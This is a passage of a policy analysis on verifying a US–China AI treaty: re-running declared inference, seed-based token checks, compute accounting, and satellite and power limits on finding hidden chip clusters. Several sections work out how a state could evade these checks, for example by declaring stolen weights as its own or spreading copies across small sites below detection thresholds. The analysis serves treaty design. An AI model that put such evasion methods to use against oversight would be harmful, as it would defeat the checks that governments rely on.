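Appendix C, which describes one hypothetical route to the agreement, is more useful than the final articles for detecting a copied model, because its early exchanges would reveal more about who has which model. In the second stage, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including their capabilities and hardware. They would also give notice of training runs and deployments above an agreed size. If a state announced a large deployment but had never announced a training run that could have produced the model, the other side would have a reason to ask where it came from. This comparison would work only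 if the state was honest about the deployment, and a model trained before the notices began would also have no announced training run.

### Why the authors leave inference alone

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights. They accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using such models, and aim only to prevent large modifications. As of August 2025, they judged that using existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement needs to be reassessed with each new generation of models.

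They write that once a model exists that is dangerous through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training, a conclusion Barnett repeated in 2026. They warn that verifying such controls might become impossible as models improve. Scher said in August 2025 that banning training but not inference suits a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous model.

### Is 16 chips too strict?

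A limit of 16 chips can look needlessly strict as a way to restrict training. The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at half of full speed would need almost 2,000 years for such a run, or nearly 200 years if better methods reduced the computation tenfold. If 50 years were long enough, even after that reduction, the agreement could allow unmonitored clusters of about 64 chips, and fewer universities and small firms would have to move their hardware.

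The calculation changes if the aim is to enforce the ban at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than those largest runs. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic, as the paper does, 64 H100s would reach that limit in six months and the post-training limit in 18 days. People could therefore break both limits on unmonitored chips.

Scher and colleagues give several other reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s, which also appear in the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website. Few individuals own that many, so hobbyists wouldn't break the rule by accident. Training on so few chips probably poses little risk as long as the research restrictions hold. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are difficult to find, but they leave open lowering it to eight. Their argument is stronger if 10^24 FLOP is the right threshold for the ban, so someone who thinks 64 chips are safe would need to argue for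 a higher limit on training.

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents is too high to stop unmonitored clusters from running copied models. Raising it to 64 would allow a cluster 5 terabytes of memory on H100s, or 41 terabytes on H20s. Reducing it to eight would achieve little, because eight H200s can still hold a one-terabyte model, and 53 H20s, which also fall within that limit, have five terabytes in total. Eleven H20s are enough for one copy, so the limit would have to fall to about 1.6 H100-equivalents to prevent all three kinds of chip from holding the model. The timetable in Appendix D never reaches clusters as small as one H100-equivalent.

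The memory cap Barnett mentions would be more direct. But the holder could compress the weights to four bits each, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 500 billion weights would then fit in 250 gigabytes, or three H20s. Some desktop computers on sale in 2025 already had 512 gigabytes of memory available to their graphics processors. A cap low enough to prevent small undeclared use would therefore affect the hobbyists whom the authors want to leave alone.

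## Checking every declared workload by re-running it

The 2025 draft agreement leaves its technical body to decide how to monitor declared chips. Two reports from July 2025 examine ways this could be done, and both cover running a model as well as training one. This makes them more relevant to copied models than designs that cover only training.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, studies five families of possible agreements, from sharing knowledge of AI risks to regulating AI-enabled weapons. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that armed forces will use AI for secret work which a treaty may still have to cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), concentrates on the engineering. It is a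 RAND working paper that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, and its lead author also wrote the 2023 study of chip inspections. Miles Brundage is an author of both reports and Scher helped write the Oxford one, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### From a declaration to a mismatch

The operator of a data centre first declares what its chips do. For training, it declares the code, the data and the intermediate weights, much as in Shavit's scheme. For inference, it declares the model's weights, the prompts and the outputs. The operator loads all of this into a small data centre that both sides trust, and the inspectors don't get to read it. Harack and colleagues call this facility a mutually verified data centre, and Baker and colleagues call it a trusted cluster.

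Separate devices at the operator's site record what the chips actually do. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers, or possibly between individual chips. An analog sensor measures a physical quantity such as power draw or temperature. Engineers can design these devices purely for security and attach at least some versions to chips already in use.

The verifier then picks declared jobs at random and repeats them in the trusted data centre. For an inference job, it feeds the declared prompts to the declared model and compares the results with the declared outputs and with any traffic the taps recorded. If they don't match, part of the declaration is probably false. The verifier also adds up the computation that all the declared jobs need and compares the sum with the total it infers from the sensors. If much of that total is unexplained, the chips have probably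 done undeclared work.

The two sides have different reasons to trust the shared data centre. The verifier supplies the chips, guards them and runs the tests, so it can rely on the results. The operator controls the outer room and everything that leaves it, so it can block radio signals with a metal cage, stop staff from carrying out storage devices, and insist that each test produce only a yes or a no.

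Results match most closely if this data centre uses the same kind of chip as the operator, but a manufacturer in the operator's country might have built in a backdoor. Emulating the chip on trusted hardware would cost about 10,000 times as much, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. They suggest that the operator could instead convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware.

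A mismatch may have an innocent cause, so Baker and colleagues would have the verifier first ask for an explanation, then sample the suspect site more heavily, and only then demand more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the verifier could require the operator to switch off its chips during the investigation.

### Six layers of checks

Re-running is one part of a larger system. A verifier must establish that the declared jobs took place as described, that they complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that the party has no large hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will exploit the weakest check, so excellent re-running achieves little if a party can easily hide a data centre. They propose six layers, each of which could in principle do the whole task alone.

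| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed certificates showing which code, data and model produced a result | Chips are hard to secure, and the verifier may not trust their makers |
| Network taps | Samples of chip traffic to compare with declared work | Nobody yet knows how to confirm a whole job from this traffic |
| Analog sensors, combined with re-running | Evidence that declared results are real and account for nearly all the chips' work | Wide margins of error |
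| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff about false declarations, hidden sites or tampering | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no cooperation from the suspect | Other parties can't easily check it |

Certificates from the chips would give the clearest view of the work they do. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

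Taps and sensors avoid this problem but have other difficulties. Links between individual chips carry terabytes a second, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. The slower links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps there could save only a sample of the data.

The layers that rely on people need little new technology. Training a frontier model involves many potential witnesses. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, not counting the people who build and maintain the data centres. In the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues describe, the operator regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. All visits last the same time, so the employer can't tell who reported something.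 Employees check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, and can report a discrepancy even if they don't know what it means. Rewards might encourage them to report, as in the US, where the Securities and Exchange Commission awarded $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

### Re-running inference when the answers vary

Inference is hard to repeat exactly because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Part of the variation is deliberate, since the computer picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The rest comes from rounding, as in re-run training, and depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. In one test, researchers removed the deliberate randomness, sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers.

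*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that allows for this. It was designed for customers who buy access to an open model from one of many vendors and want to know whether they are getting the model as advertised. When the developer of Kimi K2 compared vendors of that model, some vendors' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference version in how they used tools.

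The check relies on how most software picks tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit. The software adds a random number to each score, scaled by a setting called temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

total for token i = logit of i + temperature × random number for i

The random numbers come from a seed. If the operator has to use a seed that the verifier knows, the verifier can regenerate the same numbers and work out which token the declared model should have picked.

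Suppose the declared model scores "river" 5.0, "stream" 4.2 and "lake" 1.0. The temperature is 1, and the random numbers added to these scores are −0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The totals are 4.7, 4.8 and 1.2, so the answer should continue with "stream". If the operator's log has "river" instead, the gap is 0.1, which might be due to rounding. If it has "lake", the gap is 3.6, which is far too large to be rounding. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for machines running the declared model.

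Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the seed was shared. The method could detect that an operator had compressed a model's weights to four bits each after about 300 tokens, or a few short paragraphs. It distinguished compressed from uncompressed models almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). It also detected a wrong seed and, within a few thousand tokens on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, a less precise form of working memory. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, differences between two types of GPU made a slight change in temperature hard to detect.

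Karvonen and colleagues list running the wrong model among the deviations the check should detect. Swapping in a different model changes the scores much more than compressing the right one, so it should be easier to notice. The frontier models a treaty would cover are far larger than these two, but the method does not depend on model size.

A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the numbers inside the model as it processes text. It detects four-bit compression from just two tokens, but the fingerprints show only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Someone could write answers with a stolen model, feed them through a permitted open model and submit the open model's fingerprints, which would pass. The seed-based method would catch this because it checks how the operator chose each token.

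Baker and colleagues would rather remove the variation than allow for it. They identify six causes, including deliberate randomness, rounding and rare hardware faults, and suggest a remedy for each. The simplest remedy for most rounding differences is to convert the model's weights to whole numbers, because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order. A model that splits its work among specialised parts can also treat a prompt differently depending on which other prompts arrive with it, so the verifier would repeat the whole batch. Exact repetition would make cheating harder, but every operator would have to change its software, which the DiFR check does not require.

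Either approach takes much less computing time than a cryptographic proof. By one extrapolation, a zero-knowledge proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 41 days. Re-running is typically three to five times faster than even generating the original answer, because the verifier already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens at once.

### Accounting for the rest of the computation

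Re-running can't reveal work that is missing from the declaration, so the verifier also relies on compute accounting. In the simplest of three methods that Baker and colleagues describe,

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice.

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares that they produced 4.9 trillion tokens with the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier example. At two operations per weight for each token, that takes 4.9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can do about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at peak speed. At 20 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for 6.8 million chip-hours, leaving nearly 400,000 unexplained. About 550 chips running all month would use that many hours, and they could run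 42 copies of a one-terabyte model.

The operator may have run its chips inefficiently. But if it secretly achieved 22 per cent, it would have more than a million chip-hours left over. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume high efficiency, which could make honest but inefficient operators look suspicious. They suggest helping these operators improve, and possibly compensating those who share the methods.

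An operator might also invent extra work to fill the gap, for instance by declaring the same job several times. The verifier can look for near-duplicates. It's harder to recognise code with useless steps that the operator declared but never ran. The other two methods start from the chips' energy use and the physical signature of each job. Baker and colleagues think combining methods would narrow the margin.

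### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, or "a few years", as they put it elsewhere in the report. They expect this to take major investment in building and installing the recording devices and the trusted data centre. Monitoring what AI does inside weapons would still be very difficult after five years.

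Baker and colleagues give no date or total price. For small margins of error, the verifier might need a device on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Storing prompts and outputs for later checks would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of inference. Grants for one leading family of verification devices came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware mechanisms in 2025.

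Much of the unfinished research concerns deliberate deception. Nobody has a complete method for recognising code or data designed to fool a re-run, or for reconstructing a job from tapped traffic. Engineers also need tamper-proof enclosures and better estimates of how efficiently a given job can run. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that operators could bypass the technical layers until researchers have built these solutions and tried hard to break them.

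Later writing suggests that the work is unfinished. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out what inference checks would have to achieve to substantially slow secret training. One sufficient condition is accounting for more than 95 per cent of the computation. Another is reproducing outputs so precisely that less than 0.01 per cent of their capacity could carry hidden messages. Its author knows of no prototype that reaches any of the thresholds. The blog post *If you can't trust then verify* presents Cankaya's draft plan for rival states to check what runs in each other's data centres, and his warning that many pieces still need extensive work.

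AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It proposes combining digital records with on-site inspectors who question staff and examine the hardware. This could start much sooner, and Baker and colleagues agree that methods based on people need the least preparation. But the AI Frontiers article confidently predicts only that an unapproved training run would be hard to hide, and running a copied model takes fewer people and less equipment.

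### A copied model in a declared data centre

Suppose a state runs a thousand copies of a stolen model on 13,000 H100s at a declared site for several months. This is well within the scale that Baker and colleagues consider, so the state must submit a model for the verifier to re-run. The outcome depends on which weights the state submits and what it says about them. Neither report covers this case, so the conclusions here are inferred from the designs.

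If the state submits the stolen weights under their real name, every re-run matches because the declaration is accurate. But the verifier then knows that the state has another developer's model and can ask how the state got it. The developer can say whether it ever supplied a copy. A thief would be unlikely to choose this option, but an ally that received the model openly might.

If the state runs a stolen model but declares an open one and submits the open model's weights, re-running should expose the substitution quickly, because the open model would have chosen different tokens given the same prompts and seeds. Even if only one answer in a hundred came from the stolen model, a random sample of 300 answers would include at least one 95 per cent of the time. Re-running 300 answers of a thousand tokens each takes about five minutes of one H100's time at full speed, although a model of this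 size needs thirteen H100s to hold it. The verifier would have to test answers individually or in small groups, because averaging over many answers could hide a few mismatches.

The state could also use the open model to write answers for the verifier while the stolen model did the real work. Those answers would pass the check, but the stolen model's computation would be missing from the declaration. The accounting gap in the earlier example could hide about 42 copies, far fewer than a thousand. A state that needed only a few dozen might go undetected. Declaring the extra work as a physics simulation wouldn't help much, because the verifier can re-run parts of many simulations too.

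The most promising lie for a state with a stolen model is to submit the weights as its own. All the re-runs match and the accounts balance, because the state is running the model it submitted. Its record is the same as an honest developer's unless the rules also require it to explain where the weights came from.

Baker and colleagues list an "origin constraint" among the checks that might catch false declarations. It would require any model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. They present it as one possible safeguard for re-running, not as a treaty rule, and they don't discuss how it would apply to stolen models. Harack and colleagues include a model registry and the attestation of model fingerprints in an appendix of other verification mechanisms. A registry would distinguish the thief from the developer only if each entry had to state how the holder obtained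 the model and the verifier could check that statement. Neither report is a draft treaty, so governments would still have to write the rule.

An origin rule would require the state to produce a training history, which a thief probably doesn't have. It would also make the layers that rely on people more useful. Baker and colleagues suggest testing whether employees know what their jobs require, and whether the number of employees is normal for the work, to keep an operator from sending impostors to interviews. The same questions would be hard to answer for a state that falsely claims to have trained a frontier model, because it would need dozens or hundreds of people who could describe the failed runs, changes of plan and late repairs of a project that never took place.

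The verifier could also use the trusted data centre to compare models from different countries. If the original developer belongs to the treaty and has declared its model, the verifier could run both models with the same prompts and seeds. The outputs of unrelated models would soon differ, but a stolen copy should match the original on nearly every token, even if the thief had shuffled its internal units to change the hash. Heavy further training would weaken the match. Baker and colleagues don't propose this extension of the design, and it wouldn't detect a copy of a model from a developer outside the treaty. A match also wouldn't show which party had copied the other, so the verifier would still need their training histories.

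### Small clusters, hidden clusters and further training

Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of high-end chips for several months. A copied model running on thirteen H100s is far below that scale. They acknowledge that leaving out such cases is a drawback, since a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

They have practical reasons for the limit. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 H100s, so monitoring clusters of a few dozen AI chips would also require checking that nobody had secretly assembled a roomful of gaming computers. A small deployment would fall within the sensors' margin of error, and so few people would know about it that interviews and whistleblowers probably wouldn't help. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and network taps might cover small deployments by showing that a model's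 weights never leave approved hardware, but this protection would have to be in place before the theft.

Harack and colleagues assume that training can move to small data centres, so their monitoring would have to cover smaller sites. The threshold governments set would determine whether it covered an office with thirteen chips.

A large hidden cluster has no taps or sensors, so the verification layers that rely on people are more useful. Builders, electricians, chip suppliers and maintenance staff may all know about the site even if they have never heard of the model. A report through the treaty's own whistleblower programme would count as detection by the treaty, but a tip from a spy would not, because it doesn't depend on the treaty.

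If an operator declares further training at a declared site, the verifier can easily check it by repeating part of the run and seeing which weights it started from. Baker and colleagues also list a random start among their constraints, which would expose a copied model, as it would in Shavit's scheme. But the operator may prefer not to declare the run. Fine-tuning that uses 1 per cent of the original training's computation would need 10,000 chip-days in the earlier example. The whole run could fit within the unexplained remainder in the accounting example, which was about 16,400 chip-days.

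### Secrets in the trusted data centre

Re-running every declared workload creates security risks, and governments have often refused arms control inspections over smaller ones. Weights, training code and customers' prompts all go into the trusted data centre, where a rival could get at them, and the taps and sensors could contain hidden spying equipment.

The reports' main answer is to let a lot of information in and very little out, which should protect the weights. If each test releases only a yes or a no, which is one bit, then 10,000 tests a year release 10,000 bits. At that rate, a terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits, would take 800 million years to leak. Small secrets are harder to protect, because 10,000 bits is about half a page of text. Baker and colleagues warn that tests that released kilobytes at a time could give away algorithms or small amounts of data.

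They suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design for the recording devices. The operator could scan every device, take some apart, and keep all of them off the internet. Prompts need other protection, because banks and hospitals may not want an AI company to store them at all. Customers could keep their own logs, or the company could delete its copies after a few days. The verifier could also choose a random sample from a list of prompt hashes, without seeing any text, and the company would store only the prompts in that sample.

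None of this removes the risk of theft from inside the building. Baker and colleagues reply that operators already accept the risk of bribed staff in their own data centres. They do, but they don't have to let a rival supply the computers and run the tests there. The trusted data centre, including the Oxford report's version, could become a tempting place to steal models, like the technical body in the 2025 draft. Hardware that both sides have examined would reduce the risk, but the research on it is unfinished.

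A state with something to hide can also use secrecy as an excuse to avoid checks. The 2025 draft agreement would reduce inspectors' physical access to military sites. Harack and colleagues instead want checks that also work for military secrets, so that states have less reason to ask for an exemption. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A state that kept a stolen model out of the trusted data centre would then stand out, but so would an honest state that refused because it feared losing its own model.

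## The search for undeclared chip clusters

Taps, sensors and re-runs work only at data centres that inspectors know about, so a treaty also needs a way to find the others. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory ask how small a cluster such a search could find. They consider only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as violations require fewer chips. A violation that uses a copied model already requires very few.

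### Three tasks, eight proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under control. A verifier therefore has to keep monitored chips within the rules, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find hidden clusters.

They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable even if a violation takes few chips. The operator of a known site can cut power to the whole building if monitoring there fails, and governments can halt chip production if the tracking of new chips fails, because so few factories make them. Both tasks become more expensive as the relevant cluster shrinks, but neither becomes impossible at a particular size. The search for hidden clusters does become impossible below some size, because a smaller site gives off weaker signals and resembles many more ordinary buildings.

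Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals to see how much attention each task has received. Earlier sections discussed five of them: the 2025 draft agreement, the two reports of July 2025, and the studies by Scher and Thiergart and by Wasil and colleagues. The other three are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Three tables sort the proposed policies into 34 categories, of which 15 deal with monitored chips, 11 with new chips and only eight with hidden chips. The table on hidden chips has no entries for *Building the Pause Button* or *Keep the Future Human*.

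None of the 34 categories concerns the security, possession or transfer of weights, and none concerns where a model came from. (This is a reading of the tables; Koopmanschap and Barten don't comment on it.) The closest categories are these:

| Category | Proposals that include it | Why a copied model could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of computing use | 5 | The holder can truthfully report inference |
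| Approval before training | 4 | The holder doesn't train the model |
| Cryptographic proof of training | 4 | It applies to training runs that a party declares |
| Licences for developers or users | 2 | A licence need not ask about a model's origin |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | 2 | They identify the customer, not the model |

The tables cover only agreements enforced through hardware, and each category groups many separate policies. They therefore leave out the origin constraint that Baker and colleagues suggest and the model registry in the Oxford report's appendix. The lack of a category for model origin suggests that the idea has played little part in this literature, though individual proposals may still mention it.

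Besides the 2025 draft, two of the proposals limit a cluster's speed. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and ban clusters above 10^19, or about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. Thirteen H100s running one copied model would be under all of these limits, so even a perfect search would find no violation.

### What satellites can recognise

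A large data centre is easiest to recognise by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, and almost all of that power becomes heat. Removing it takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks unusual.

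A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, of a type that 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have. Photographs from aircraft show more detail than satellite images but still show only the outside of the building, and a state can refuse overflights.

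Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, based on a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four small sites are weak evidence for a general limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on this single analysis, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might reveal smaller sites. Still, their account of cooling equipment makes it plausible that detection gets much harder somewhere in this range.

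Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws nearly constant power, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which could hold 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and that omits the millions of other businesses with similar power use. Wasil and colleagues also note that detecting smaller violations may require more precise energy monitoring. An operator who generates power on site avoids utility records.

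### Chips with a known owner and no known address

Investigators can also follow chips through sales records, permits and company documents. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 per cent of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It had traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were attributed to China without a named company, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

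Researchers have since located more sites. According to a 16 September 2026 update to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, its data cover 86 sites with 44 per cent of global AI computing power. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts chips and the other computing power, and the largest sites tend to have the fastest chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then examine permits and company disclosures. This works well for companies that advertise their data centres, but it provides little evidence about how many sites a secretive government could hide.

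Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At thirteen H100s per copy, even 100,000 could run nearly 7,700 copies of a one-terabyte model.

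### The draft agreement's estimates

The 2025 draft agreement rates the methods for finding existing chips by cluster size. These are its ratings for international verification, where one state checks another:

| Cluster in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registering it | Time to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
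| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No rating |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | No rating | No rating |

These estimates roughly agree with Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about methods that don't depend on a site's appearance. They rate supply chain tracking, inspections and whistleblower programmes as very useful at all four sizes. Inspectors would visit places with suspiciously high power use, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that human sources work equally well at every size, since a smaller site has fewer employees and leaves fewer records. Their doubt seems justified for a hundred chips in an existing military building, where a state could choose a few trusted people to run them.

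For clusters of 1,000 and 100 chips, the deadlines are slightly shorter than the time each would need to break the training ban. Scher and colleagues explain that large clusters are the most urgent because they can reach the training limits fastest. But a copied model needs no training. A hundred H100s can hold seven copies, which could run from the first day for more than three months before the deadline.

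### Deliberate concealment

The limits so far apply to sites that the operator isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Governments have ways to disguise even the power supply. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, within the range of the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors would struggle to find well-guarded sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden. They suggest also asking suppliers of data-centre equipment, since a hidden site needs many specialised parts besides AI chips.

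*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed, using 150 to 200 megawatts. Other states would have trouble finding it once it was running. In open coastal water, currents would usually disperse the heat before it caused a recognisable change at the surface. A floating microphone could pick up the hum of the transformers only within about 5 to 20 kilometres, mostly inside the host state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and offshore platforms produce a similar hum.

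Construction is much harder to hide. Underwater pods need shipyards that can build pressure vessels, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, so satellites could watch both. Maintenance is also a large obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many common faults in such clusters require somebody to clean or reconnect a part by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that states would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

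Teague and colleagues analyse only training, and running a copied model would avoid much of the maintenance problem. In training, one fault can stop thousands of chips. If the chips instead run a thousand separate copies of a finished model, a fault stops only one copy, which the operator can leave switched off. Microsoft kept a sealed pod of 864 servers off Orkney for two years, and less than 1 per cent of them failed, although they contained no AI chips. Roughly ten pods of the size Teague and colleagues assume would hold about 13,000 H100s. The operator would still need a cable ship, so an industrial building would remain the easier choice.

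### Dividing the copies among small sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the number of chips needed for a dangerous model to fall over time as training methods and hardware improve. At the low-end estimate of a threefold gain in training efficiency each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips would need only thirteen after about six years. Someone who copies a trained model's weights doesn't need the large training cluster and can run the model on thirteen chips the same day.

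The power figures below use Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. One copy means a copy of the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples, and the fine-tuning takes 1 per cent as much computation as the original million-chip-day run.

| Use | H100s | Power | Above the satellite limit of about 10 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 13 | 17 kW | No |
| Fine-tuning in ten days | 1,000 | 1.3 MW | No |
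| 1,000 copies, compressed to four bits per weight | 4,000 | 5 MW | No |
| 1,000 copies | 13,000 | 17 MW | Yes, at a single site |
| 3,000 copies | 39,000 | 51 MW | Yes, at a single site |
| Training a frontier model | 10,000–100,000 | 13–130 MW | Yes |

The search has practically no chance of catching small undeclared use. Thirteen H100s need about as much electricity as seven kettles, or roughly 1/600 of the satellite detection limit. Fine-tuning also uses far less power than that limit, and the model's holder could do the same fine-tuning in 100 days with 100 chips in a shipping container.

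Whether large undeclared use exceeds the limit depends on which chips the holder uses and how they are arranged. A thousand uncompressed copies on H100s at a single site would be above the limit, but on H20s they might fall just below it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. H20s are usually rated at 400 watts each, so the 11,000 in the earlier example would need about 9 megawatts.

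The holder can also divide the copies among many buildings, since the copies hardly need to communicate with one another. Three thousand copies could run at 40 sites with about 1,000 H100s each, and every site could look like a supermarket or a hospital from above.

Spreading the copies has a drawback for the holder, because every extra site means more builders, technicians and deliveries. If investigators had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of finding each site, they would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 within a year. With a 1 per cent chance for each, this falls to 33 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that human sources and supply records would be more useful here than satellites. Finding a single site would be enough to register the case under the 2025 draft.

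Another option is to run fewer copies for longer. A hundred copies working for ten months produce as much text as a thousand copies in one month, and they need only 1,300 H100s. This might suit a weapons design project that can wait, but not an army that needs thousands of answers at once. Slowing down training is less practical for frontier models, because 1,000 H100s running at the 40 per cent of full speed assumed earlier would need about 40 years to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025.

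A state that can run a copied model at a declared site does not need a hidden cluster. Stricter checks at declared sites would give it a reason to hide the work, so the search for undeclared clusters would become more important as those checks improved.

Training a frontier successor to the copied model is the use most likely to expose a party, because it takes many closely connected chips. Running thousands of copies at once could also expose a party, because 3,000 copies take 39,000 H100s, which are hard to buy unnoticed if suppliers report their sales. But a state that already has 100,000 smuggled chips wouldn't need to buy any.

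## Verification after a dangerous model already exists

If inspectors can't find small clusters, a treaty is safe only as long as no dangerous model can run on them. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), helped write the 2025 draft agreement. He later listed 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rated how hard each would be to reverse. He thinks governments could recover from tampering with chip monitors or from states refusing inspections. He rates five of the developments as almost impossible to reverse, and three of these concern dangerous models: their creation, their release, and the release of models that can operate without human help.

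His category of "catastrophically dangerous" models includes any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, give substantial help in developing one that could, or be modified to do either.

Barnett thinks containing a dangerous model that already exists may be prohibitively difficult, because governments would have to monitor inference even on small clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody could verify that every copy was gone.

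### Copies that nobody can prove are gone

Training produces many copies of a model. Ordinary training of a model with 500 billion weights takes about 8 terabytes of memory, and 10,000 H100s have 800 terabytes, so up to a hundred copies could be in the chips' memory at once. Those copies disappear when the power goes off, but saved checkpoints stay on disk.

Inspectors can watch a developer destroy a disk, but they cannot tell from that whether other disks hold copies of the weights. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because removing uranium from a store leaves less behind, whereas copying weights leaves the original intact. Tamper-proof logs kept throughout training would help, but Barnett points out that weights could still leak through a side channel, or might have leaked before any surveillance began.

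Research on making models forget data runs into the same difficulty. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a user's device has correctly removed the influence of certain data from a model. The proof guarantees that all later outputs come from the corrected model, but not that the old version is gone, since the device may still hold an archived copy. The paper treats secure deletion as a separate problem that often requires trusted hardware. A treaty could likewise control which models run without proving that the others no longer exist.

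### Whether a dangerous model would fit on a small cluster

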